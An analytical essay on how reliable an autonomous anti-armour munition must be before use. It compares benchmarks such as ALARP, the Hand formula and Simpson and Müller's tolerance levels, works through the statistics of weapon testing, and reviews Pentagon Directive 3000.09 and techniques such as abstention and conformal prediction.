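CNA recommends that states compare how often autonomous and non-autonomous weapons hit the wrong people or objects. If the autonomous weapon does so less often, using it may count as a feasible precaution under Article 57. This benchmark suits commanders, who usually choose between particular weapons rather than between machines and humans in general.

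Figures for different weapons may not measure the same thing, however, so two weapons with the same figure are not necessarily equally safe. An earlier CNA analysis found that about 8% of American drone strikes in Pakistan since 2011 appeared to cause civilian casualties. The munition, at two errors per thousand trucks, also has an 8% chance of hitting a truck if forty pass. The drone figure counts any strike that harmed civilians, including people who happened to be near a correctly chosen target. The munition's figure covers only mistaken targets, so it leaves out a farmworker who dies beside a real tank. It is also a rate per forty trucks rather than per strike.

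Comparing single strikes also leaves out how often an army uses each weapon. If the munition makes half as many mistakes per launch as the alternative, but is so cheap that the army launches ten times as many, the army will hit five times as many trucks by mistake.

Besides using another weapon, the commander may be able to wait until the trucks have gone, block the road, or call off the attack. A comparison that leaves out these options makes the munition look more necessary than it is.

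### A fixed maximum

A fixed limit on errors would avoid arguments about what to compare the weapon with. Airforce Technology, a trade publication, comes close to proposing one for systems that tell friendly forces from enemies. It suggests aiming for Six Sigma, a manufacturing target of fewer than four errors per million, because an error rate of 2.5% over 10,000 missions could mean 250 friendly-fire incidents.

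A limit set in advance would also make it harder to relax the standard quietly. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, which opposes a ban, expects many weapons based on machine learning to fail rigorous tests, perhaps all of them for a time. It warns that manufacturers and interested armed forces may then press for lower requirements.

An error limit means little without a stated denominator. For example, if forty trucks pass on each mission, a limit of four errors per million missions is forty times stricter than four per million trucks.

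A fixed limit can also backfire. Suppose the limit is one truck in 10,000. The munition hits two, but the only other weapon that could stop an urgent attack would hit ten. Enforcing the limit would then lead to more civilian deaths. The limit also gives an army that already meets it no reason to make its weapon safer, even if it could do so for almost nothing.

### As low as reasonably practicable

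British safety regulation deals with that last problem by requiring companies to keep reducing risks as far as reasonably practicable, a principle known as ALARP. Blanchard and colleagues note that it is important in safety-critical industries and the British health system. The principle divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable ones. British courts have long held that a company may skip a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

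Learned Hand's negligence formula, B < P × L, also weighs a precaution's burden against the probability and size of the loss, but favours safety less strongly. If a precaution only reduces the probability, P should be the size of that reduction. Suppose a thermal camera would add $20,000 to the price of each munition and cut the chance of hitting a truck on a mission from 8% to 4%. If a driver's death counts as a $5 million loss, the expected benefit is 0.04 × $5 million, or $200,000. That is ten times the cost, so leaving out the camera would be negligent.

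The result depends heavily on the value of L. An army that counted only a $10,000 compensation payment would put the expected benefit at $400 and leave the camera out. Talbert and Wolfendale argue that few if any civilian deaths from American drone strikes are excusable "honest mistakes". They want armed forces to adopt a principle of the moral equality of non-combatants when assessing acceptable risk. On a natural reading, this principle would require an army to value the truck driver's life as highly as that of a civilian at home.

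The burden, B, is even harder to estimate when it is a loss of military advantage, such as the tanks that escape if the munition's threshold is higher. Lives are then at stake on both sides of the formula, and the commander who estimates the advantage also benefits from taking less care. Someone who thinks one side is fighting an unjust war may object to counting that side's military advantage at all.

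The formula also ignores who bears the loss. A pedestrian near a school faces some danger from cars but probably benefits from roads and deliveries, while the truck drivers may gain nothing from the munition and never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller also weigh the cost of making a system safer against its value and the expected harm from failure, but they separately consider who bears that cost and harm.

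A favourable calculation also could not justify an attack by itself, because the law prohibits attacks directed at civilians however large the military advantage. The formula works best for precautions that require money or time, such as better cameras and more trials, and much less well for deciding whether to accept civilian deaths to save soldiers.

ALARP also doesn't determine where the unacceptable band begins, so regulators would have to set that boundary in some other way. If the best classifier anyone can build mistakes one truck in ten for a tank, its risk may be as low as practicable and still be far too high.

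### Simpson and Müller's tolerance levels

Simpson and Müller combine the human benchmark with a version of this principle. They start from bridges, for which a regulator sets a tolerance level, meaning how reliable the bridge must be, and specifies the loads, temperatures and earthquakes it must withstand. If a seven-ton truck brings down a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is at fault. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is at fault, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because the money needed to make it stronger could have done more good elsewhere.

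Regulators would decide how reliably a weapon must attack only combatants. Engineers would have to build it to that level, and commanders would have to use it only in the conditions for which it was approved. Even then, some civilians might die without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller imagine a required level that would allow one attack on a non-combatant for every hundred on combatants.

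Nobody could tell from a single strike whether a weapon meets the required level of reliability. Simpson and Müller compare the weapon to a malaria drug that is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in a thousand. One patient's hallucination does not show that the drug is too dangerous, because that depends on how many other people took it. Likewise, investigators of one burnt grain truck would need records of many other launches to judge the weapon.

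Simpson and Müller set two conditions for how reliable a weapon must be, and the stricter one applies. The weapon must pose less risk to non-combatants than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as technologically feasible.

They defend these conditions against the objection that autonomous weapons protect one country's soldiers by endangering another country's civilians. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, which reduces expected deaths to 20. Another reduces expected deaths to 11, but only by raising the risk to 1 in 100,000 for one million people while lowering it to 1 in 19 million for the other 19 million.

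Simpson and Müller reply that the risk autonomous weapons pose to civilians should be compared with the risk civilians already face from human soldiers. A dam could collapse and drown the villagers below it, but they are still better off with the dam if floods would have been more dangerous without it. If autonomous weapons remove the risk to soldiers and reduce the risk to civilians, everyone is safer, though not equally.

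This reply is good if each civilian is safer, but an average does not guarantee that. Human soldiers might almost never mistake a combine harvester for a tank, while the classifier does so regularly. Total civilian deaths could then fall while harvester drivers faced more danger than before, which is the problem with Lenman's uneven policy. A regulator would therefore need error rates for different kinds of vehicle and for the people who use them, as well as an overall rate.

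The demand that risk be as low as "technologically feasible" also seems too strong. Taken literally, it would require an army to pay any price for a slightly better classifier, and Simpson and Müller do not hold bridge builders to such a standard. They describe anything less as a failure to take "reasonable precautions", so they may have meant something closer to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable").

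They conclude "Regulate; don't ban", and would have weapons licensed only after thorough testing and inspection. They thought it feasible that within about a decade, weapons would accurately distinguish armoured vehicles and artillery from other vehicles by their heat and shape, but they also expected enemies to learn which camouflage worked. They accept that the law might reasonably impose strict liability, because this would encourage armies to reduce deaths.

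### Reliable for which task and which user?

Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* that no weapon has a single level of reliability. A rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory may jam more often in a forest, and more often still in a swamp or desert. Reliability also depends on the user, because a trained marine who clears sand out of the breech will have fewer problems than a novice. Wood therefore asks how reliable a weapon is for a particular task and user. The right comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones, not between a machine and a human.

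Wood also distinguishes unreliable weapons from ones that reliably do something unwanted. A radar-homing missile may attack a civilian transmitter because it generally heads for the strongest radio source. In that case the missile has worked as designed, and Wood blames whoever launched it near civilian transmitters.

Wood is right that a test score from one setting shouldn't count as approval for every other, and this also improves on the simple human benchmark. But a commander who knows how reliable the munition is when they use it over a particular road still doesn't know whether to launch. Someone could accept everything Wood says about context and still think one mistake in ten is good enough.

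A user's skill also helps less with this munition than with a rifle. The marine can clear the breech between shots, but the commander cannot correct the classifier once the munition is searching on its own. The commander's skill matters mostly in choosing where and when to launch.

### Putting the risks on a scale

Blanchard and colleagues adapt a more systematic way of accounting for context from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They begin with the magnitude of a risk, which combines the likelihood and severity of a harm. This magnitude depends on hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. For the munition, the hazard includes the classifier's errors and the size of the warhead. Exposure is who and what is in the search area. Drivers are more vulnerable if they have no warning or no other road to take. The response includes safeguards such as time limits and remote shutdown.

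They then place the risk in a table with five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood. In their sample table, a "serious" harm is a negligible risk if its likelihood is at most 20% and an extreme risk if its likelihood is above 60%. If hitting a grain truck counts as serious, the munition's 8% risk in summer would be negligible, and its risk in a wet autumn, which could be 87%, would be extreme. Few people would call an 8% chance of killing a driver negligible. Blanchard and colleagues present the table as a starting point and discuss alternatives with continuous scales, which would at least distinguish an 8% risk from a 0.1% one.

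Weak background knowledge can raise the rating. If an estimate in the lowest band rests on poor evidence, they suggest treating it like a well-supported estimate in the next band up. For a serious harm, this would raise the munition's rating from negligible to high. The adjustment is crude, but it gives armies a reason to run more trials, since poor evidence makes a weapon harder to approve.

Finally, they consider risk appetite, meaning how much risk a community will accept to achieve its aims. They suggest a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, which in simplified notation is

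priority of the principle = (I × w₁) / (C × w₂).

Here I is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and C is how important the weapon is to a competing interest such as national security. The weights w₁ and w₂ are the general importance the community gives to the principle and the interest. When the weights are equal, an I of 4 and a C of 2 give a result of 2, which favours protecting the principle. With the same weights, an I of 2 and a C of 4 give 0.5, which favours the weapon.

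Blanchard and colleagues chose not to assign numbers to real principles, because states have not agreed on any and the choice could look arbitrary. They think the limits should come from discussion in a legitimate international forum, but admit that it is hard to say who belongs to the community concerned. Who belongs matters because a government that wants the munition and a driver who must pass beneath it would probably choose very different weights. The framework makes it clearer what people disagree about, but they still have to agree on a limit.

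### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Whichever benchmark an army adopts, a single figure for the munition's performance can mislead. Suppose 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles cross the search area. The classifier detects 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones, and the army sends enough munitions to strike every flagged vehicle. On average, the classifier flags 19 military vehicles and 9.8 civilian ones, so 34% of the strikes are false engagements (9.8 / 28.8).

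Yet the classifier labels 989 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, which makes it 98.9% accurate. Its accuracy is high because nearly all the vehicles are civilian and it labels most of those correctly. A classifier that never flagged anything would find no tanks but would still be 98% accurate on this road.

With *M* military vehicles, *C* civilian vehicles, a detection rate *d* and a false-flag rate *f*, the share of false engagements is *fC* / (*fC* + *dM*). Changing either the traffic or the false-flag rate makes a large difference:

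| Vehicles in the area | False-flag rate | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Overall accuracy | Share of strikes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 military, 980 civilian | 1 in 100 | 19 | 9.8 | 98.9% | 34% |
| 20 military, 20 civilian | 1 in 100 | 19 | 0.2 | 97% | about 1% |
| 20 military, 980 civilian | 1 in 10,000 | 19 | about 0.1 | 99.9% | about 0.5% |

The same classifier is less accurate overall on the quieter road, but a far smaller share of its strikes are mistaken. A commander who compared only the accuracy figures would prefer the busy road, even though the munitions would hit about ten civilian vehicles there and probably none on the quieter road.

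An accuracy figure can help engineers compare two classifiers on the same images, but it isn't enough to estimate how many civilian vehicles a mission is likely to hit. For that, a commander needs a count of the civilian traffic and the rate at which the classifier mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones in similar conditions. To work out what share of engagements would be against civilian vehicles, the commander also needs the detection rate and an estimate of how many military vehicles are there.

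Even with a clear limit, whether the classifier is reliable enough depends on the road. Simpson and Müller's illustrative level of one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, applied here to vehicles, would allow about 0.19 civilian strikes for every 19 military ones. With a false-flag rate of 1 in 100, the classifier almost meets that limit on the quiet road. On the busy road, its civilian strikes are about fifty times the limit, and it would need a false-flag rate of roughly 1 in 5,000 to comply.

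## Can testing show that a weapon meets the standard?

To launch over the busy road, an army would need a classifier that mistakes no more than about one civilian vehicle in 5,000 for a military one. Testers have to check this by showing the classifier civilian vehicles and counting its mistakes, because nobody can establish it by inspecting the classifier's weights. For a limit this strict, they need about 15,000 vehicles even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

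### How many trials a claim needs

Take an easier claim, that the munition mistakes fewer than 1 truck in 1,000 for a tank. The developers fly it without a warhead over roads like the one in the farmland. Each civilian vehicle it sees is one trial, which fails if the munition would have attacked. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developers keep going until a munition exactly at the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

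(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, *n* is 2,995, and for 1 in 10,000 it is 29,956. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, dividing 3 by the limit gives a good estimate.

Statisticians call this 95% confidence. It means that a munition no better than the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that a munition that passes is 95% likely to be good enough.

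One failure makes the test longer, because the developers must also allow for the chance that a bad munition fails exactly once:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

If one failure occurs, testers need 4,742 trials to support a failure-rate limit of 1 in 1,000, and about 47,400 to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. With two failures, the 1 in 1,000 limit requires about 6,300 trials.

The developers should decide how many failures to allow before testing starts. If they plan for 2,995 trials with no failures, but extend the test to 4,742 trials after seeing one, a munition whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has about a 7.6% chance of passing, because the extension gives it a second try. Allowing one failure from the outset is often better, because a good munition, with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 26% chance of failing the shorter test through bad luck but only an 8% chance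 of failing the longer one.

The same arithmetic applies to the report the two commanders disagreed about, in which the munition attacked two trucks out of a thousand. The best estimate of the rate is two in a thousand, which gives an 8% chance of hitting at least one of forty trucks. But at 95% confidence the trials rule out only rates above about 6.3 in a thousand, and at that rate the chance is 22%. The commander who refused to launch therefore had a stronger case than the best estimate suggested.

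### Trials that repeat one another

Real trials are seldom independent. Forty trucks that pass in one afternoon share the same road, light and mud. If the classifier identifies the first truck correctly, it will probably identify most of the others correctly too, but mud that causes one error may cause it to misclassify the whole convoy.

Suppose the developers record 300 scenes and run the munition's software on each one 100 times, varying the height and direction of approach a little. They get 30,000 runs without a failure, which looks like enough for a claim of 1 in 10,000. Survey statisticians have a standard discount for this situation. If each scene has *m* runs, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same scene, then

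equivalent independent trials = total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

The divisor measures how much more the average of *m* correlated results varies than the average of *m* independent ones. When ρ is 0, the runs of a scene are independent and each counts in full, but when ρ is 1, all 100 runs give the same result and count as one. With an assumed ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 30,000 runs carry as much information as about 594 independent runs. Using that number in the zero-failure formula is an approximation, but it shows how much weaker the claim becomes.

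| Scenes | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent trials (ρ = 0.5) | Error rates that a clean record rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 30,000 | 594 | above about 1 in 200 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 30,000 | 5,455 | above about 1 in 1,800 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | above about 1 in 10,000 |

Running the 300 scenes a million times each would hardly help, since the equivalent number of independent runs can never exceed 300 / 0.5 = 600. The developers also can't measure ρ from a test without failures, because every result is the same. If ρ were 0.1, the 30,000 runs would be equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones. If the software replays identical recordings, ρ is 1, because each scene gets the same score every time. A reviewer who reads about 30,000 successful tests should therefore ask how many different roads, days and vehicles they involved.

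Even independent trials can miss a high error rate on a rare kind of vehicle. If one vehicle in a hundred is a combine harvester, 3,000 randomly filmed vehicles will include about 30 of them. A clean record on those 30 rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above 9.5%, so the munition might still attack one harvester in eleven. To protect harvester drivers, developers need to seek out more harvesters for testing.

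### What self-driving cars taught

Makers of driverless cars faced the same statistical problem earlier and on a much larger scale. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. People died on American roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected, and the same hundred cars would need some 400 years to drive that far. By 2016, Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles.

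Those numbers are so large because fatal crashes are very rare per mile. Reported injuries were about seventy times more common, and Kalra and Paddock thought a few million miles could be enough to assess injury and crash rates. Checking a limit of 1 in 1,000 trucks takes even less testing, so weapon testers need a smaller sample than carmakers. But carmakers could test on the same public roads where they meant to operate, with a trained person ready to take over, while weapon developers often have to guess which roads and which war to test for.

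Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone. According to the engineering news site GlobalSpec, they suggested supplementing it with methods such as accelerated testing, simulators, mathematical modelling and pilot studies.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, one safety researcher points out that nobody develops a car without precautions that justify some confidence in it before it sets off. The researcher and colleagues therefore now ask instead how much accident-free driving adds to that confidence.

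For the munition, engineers might believe that the error rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, and then see 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If they were 90% sure of the lower rate beforehand, they should now be about 96% sure, but if they were only 50% sure, they should now be about 71% sure. The same trials lead to quite different conclusions depending on how sure the engineers were at the start. The post acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove.

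This approach seems to suit brakes better than classifiers. Engineers know a good deal about how brakes wear out before they test a new set. They know much less about a network whose weights nobody can interpret, so most of their confidence before a new test has to come from earlier tests. The person who estimates that confidence may also work for the company that sells the weapon. A reviewer could reasonably start from a pessimistic estimate and require the developer to justify raising it.

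### Simulated roads and real enemies

Simulation helps most with rare cases. Engineers can render a harvester at dusk, in rain and from many angles without having to find one on the road. They can also test thousands of simulated harvesters and weight the results by how common harvesters are on real roads. Suppose the weapon attacks 5% of simulated harvesters and 1 in 10,000 other civilian vehicles. If harvesters make up 1% of civilian traffic, the overall rate of attacks on civilian vehicles is 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 6 in 10,000. Harvesters account for five-sixths of that rate, which a few thousand road trials would probably not have made clear.

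The accuracy of these figures depends on how realistic the rendered images are. A network can respond to a quirk of computer graphics just as it can to mud, so engineers need to recreate real scenes in the simulator and compare the network's results on the real and simulated versions. Counting errors in real flights is a weak check on the simulated error rate. For example, 500 flights past civilian vehicles without an error would rule out only rates above about 6 in 1,000, so they could not confirm a simulated rate of 1 in 10,000.

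Comparing scores is more informative, because every flight produces a score. If a real truck scores 0.30 for armour and its simulated copy scores 0.05, the simulation makes the classifier look safer than it is, even though neither score would trigger an attack. Engineers should make this comparison separately for each season and type of vehicle, because a simulator tuned to July roads might reproduce November roads badly. They should also use scenes that they did not use to build the simulator.

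Rendering cannot fully account for an enemy who adapts. The calculations so far assume that the vehicles the munition will encounter resemble a random draw from those in the trials. An opposing army that sees what the munition attacks can break that assumption with new disguises and decoys. A team hired to play the enemy would find some of these tricks in advance, but fixing them would not let the developers calculate the probability that a new one would succeed.

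### How the Pentagon tests and approves

The most detailed public rules are probably those of the US Department of Defense. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 policy, requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries", stay within the time and area its users intended, and be robust enough to minimize failures and their consequences.

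A weapon like the munition also needs a senior review. Three top officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Before development, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the test plans suit the harm an unintended engagement could do. Before fielding, they check the test results, operator training, the legal review and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use.

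Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects do not need this review. Neither do semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive distinguishes a specific group from a class much as Norway and the Chair did in Geneva. The munition would therefore need the review if its mission is to search for armour in general, but a version built to attack only formations that an operator has selected might not.

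Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case between the two. A brigade launches drones at a tank formation it spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one. The directive's testing rules apply in either case.

The directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it contains none itself. In its glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. It is reasonable not to demand perfection, since a weapon could meet that demand by never firing. But a reviewer with 30,000 clean runs of 300 scenes could not tell from the directive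 whether to approve the munition.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the testing rules, so on paper the army must still test the weapon.

Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies any of this. Breaking Defense reports that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has revealed little about how it has used the process since. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited waivers, and noted that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been active in armed drone operations.

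The rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews of it. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires standard methods for testing AI and plans for a dedicated test range. Standard methods would improve testing if they specified how to count correlated trials and what confidence to require.

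Congress may put more of this into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would codify the review and set criteria for testing. The draft largely follows a bill by two senators. That bill's text (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) would also require the department to categorise each weapon by the human judgment needed to limit risks to its own personnel and to civilians.

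The committee's draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful to testers because they can reveal a risk before any failure occurs. A truck that scores 0.88 against a threshold of 0.90 for attack is unharmed, but a hundred such trucks would alert testers to a danger that they could not see from a record of no failures. Liang expected the draft's passage through Congress to be uncertain, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

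### Who is left to do the testing?

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for much of this work, and the director's office checks whether weapons function in realistic conditions. Under the directive, the office approves operational test plans for major programmes, judges whether the testing was rigorous, sets standards for collecting data after fielding, and directs some of the retesting when a weapon changes.

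In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, although the Senate draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons function as expected. The effect on any particular weapon is hard to see from outside, but when retesting depends on the office to order it, a smaller staff will probably notice fewer of the changes that call for it. The armed services can run their own trials, but their interest in acquiring the weapon is a good reason to have someone else test it too.

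The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has found similar gaps elsewhere. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the GAO found the division promoting responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were still incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. An earlier GAO report, summarised in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), made 13 recommendations for improving the department's testing policies, partly to get weapons to troops sooner.

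Speed and testing need not conflict. Oliverio quotes Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, who thinks people should see responsible AI and AI that works in operations as the same thing. He thinks testing helps operators understand what a system does well and badly.

In Britain, by contrast, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out the weapons review, advising at the main stages of a purchase. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that the ministry's rules on AI, issued in November 2024, call for "appropriate human oversight" and that NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A lawyer could not derive an acceptable error rate from either phrase. States publish very little about how much confidence their reviewers require, so British reviewers might be stricter or more lenient than American ones.

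### How sure should reviewers be?

Boulanin asks whether reviewers should accept a weapon that recognises 30, 80 or 100 percent of lawful targets. Reviewers also need a confidence level for that rate, which depends on how many targets were tested. If the weapon recognised eight tanks out of ten, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 44% and 97%, but with 800 out of a thousand the range narrows to between about 77% and 82%. The error rate for trucks needs its own confidence level too.

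Meeting Davison's demand for very high confidence takes fewer extra trials than one might expect. With no failures, showing that the failure rate is within a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 693 independent trials at 50% confidence, 2,995 at 95%, 4,603 at 99% and 6,905 at 99.9%. Moving from 95% to 99% adds only about half as many trials again, while a limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, though 95% and 99% are common elsewhere. For a weapon that will fly over civilian traffic, 50% would be indefensible, because a munition exactly at the limit would pass half the time. There is little excuse for accepting less than 95%, and 99% seems a fair demand when testers can use recorded scenes.

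Even a high confidence level accounts only for random sampling error, not for the chance that the developers filmed the wrong roads, trusted a poor simulator or underestimated the enemy. Reviewers should ask for the error limit, the confidence level, the number of distinct scenes and the filming conditions. Another expert could then check the claim, and a commander could compare those conditions with the view from the launch point.

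### When an update needs a new review

After a system's first operational tests, the Pentagon's directive requires suitable testing of any further change to make sure that it has not weakened critical safety features. The directive requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the weapon falls outside the earlier approval.

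It isn't obvious which category a retrained network belongs to. Retraining changes the numbers that determine what the munition attacks, though an engineer could say that the algorithm is still the same. The directive also requires proof, before fielding, that people can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. That is sensible, but the faster an army can change a classifier, the more often somebody has to retest it.

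A workable rule would be to retest after every change to the weights or the threshold, and to repeat the full review when the change adds new kinds of target or new places, or when the retest no longer supports the approved error limit. Retesting need not take long, because the developers can keep their recorded scenes and run each new version through all of them overnight. Trials of the old version may still provide some evidence, and *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions later work on how to carry confidence over when a car or its use changes. But a small change to a network can alter its behaviour in unexpected situations, so the old trials should get only modest credit.

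Overnight retesting can mislead in two ways. First, if the developers train the next version on the scenes where the last one failed, a clean result on those scenes is little evidence that it meets the standard. Somebody outside the team should hold a separate set of scenes that the developers never see, and replace it regularly. Second, repeated attempts make it more likely that a version passes by chance. If the developers try ten versions, each exactly at the limit, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reviewers therefore need to know about the versions that failed as well as the one that passed.

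Suppose the enemy covers its tanks with tyres and the developers retrain the classifier that evening. By morning, they know the new version recognises the disguised tanks, but it has also flagged six of 15,000 recorded civilian vehicles, while the old version flagged none. Six failures are too many to support a limit of 1 in 5,000. The army could use the new version against tanks in empty country and keep the old one for the farm road, where it will miss some of the disguised tanks.

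## Can better technology make the standard workable?

The overnight update made the munition better at finding disguised tanks but more likely to attack trucks. Besides retraining, engineers can build the weapon so that uncertainty prevents an attack, or so that a simpler component can stop the learned one. Several of these techniques have mathematical guarantees, but each guarantee rests on an assumption that may not hold in war.

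### Holding fire when unsure

The simplest change is to let the munition fly on when its classifier is unsure. This works best if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the vehicles that score 0.9 for armour are armoured. A common way to calibrate them is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw numbers by a constant before converting them into scores. Developers choose the constant that makes the scores best fit a set of labelled images. With a constant of 2, the tank that scored 0.92 earlier would score 0.67.

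But the harvester's score would also drop to 0.67, because its raw numbers were lower but had the same gaps between them. The munition still could not distinguish the two. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports experiments in which temperature scaling likewise improved calibration but did not help to choose which cases to decline. Ensembles, in which developers train several networks separately and combine their scores, did improve that choice.

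Suppose that holding fire when unsure cuts the munition's rate of wrongly flagging civilian vehicles from 1% to 0.1%, but also cuts its rate of detecting military vehicles from 95% to 70%. The table applies these figures to the busy road, with 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles, and assumes that the munition strikes every vehicle it flags.

| Rule | Military vehicles struck | Military vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles struck | Share of strikes that are false |
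|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack whenever the classifier flags a vehicle | 19 | 1 | 9.8 | 34% |
| Hold fire when unsure | 14 | 6 | about 1 | about 6.5% |
| Hold fire when unsure, but the scores no longer separate right from wrong | 14 | 6 | 7.2 | 34% |

The army misses six military vehicles instead of one, and spares about nine civilian ones. That looks like a good exchange unless the five additional military vehicles go on to do terrible harm. The army still strikes about seven civilian vehicles for every hundred military ones, well above Simpson and Müller's illustrative level of one.

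The last row shows what happens if the munition's confidence no longer indicates whether a match is correct. The munition then declines correct and incorrect matches in equal proportion, so it still gives up five tanks but spares fewer than three civilian vehicles. Something close to this happens with overhead imagery. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large models built for such images and had them decline the 10% of cases in which they were least confident. As the images became less familiar, the gain in accuracy from declining shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models it turned negative. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* found a similar drop for a cancer detector given images from a different hospital.

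A model's confidence can also stay high when the evidence is poor. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that Gemini, Google's model, changed its confidence only modestly when given a third of the usual video frames. A munition with only a brief view of a truck between trees might be similarly overconfident about what it has detected.

### Conformal prediction

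Conformal prediction replaces the developers' choice of threshold with a calculation. Its output is a set of labels instead of a single one, and the set becomes larger when the network is less sure. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), which applies the method to medical language models, gives a simple version. For the munition, it would work like this:

1. The developers choose an error rate they will accept, say ε = 1%.
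2. They collect *N* labelled images that the network has not trained on, say 999. This is the calibration set.
3. For each image, they compute 1 minus the score that the network gave to the correct label. A high result means that the network did badly.
4. They sort the results from lowest to highest and take the one at position *k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, rounding up. Here *k* is 990. Suppose the result at that position is 0.85.
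5. In flight, the software puts into the set every label whose own result is at most 0.85, which means every label that scores at least 0.15.
6. The munition attacks only if the set contains "armoured vehicle" and nothing else.

If a vehicle scores 0.92 for "armoured vehicle" and 0.05 for "truck", the set is {armoured vehicle} and the munition attacks. If the scores are 0.70 and 0.25, the set is {armoured vehicle, truck} and the munition flies on.

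The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks, which *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses to decide when to raise an alert during test flights. Suppose the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that any ordering of the 1,000 images was equally likely. The new image's result is then equally likely to fall at any position from 1 to 1,000. The chance that it falls within the first 990 is at least 99%, and whenever it does, the set includes the correct label. The argument holds regardless of how the network works or whether its scores are calibrated, so the method appeals to people who cannot interpret a network's weights.

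The guarantee is an average over all vehicles like those in the calibration set, and it allows ten errors in a thousand. If all ten are trucks that produce the set {armoured vehicle}, and the munition strikes them and all 20 tanks, a third of its strikes hit trucks. If harvesters make up 1% of the vehicles, the network could get every harvester wrong and the guarantee would still hold. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which a method reaches 90% coverage by covering all the familiar cases and systematically failing on the unfamiliar ones.

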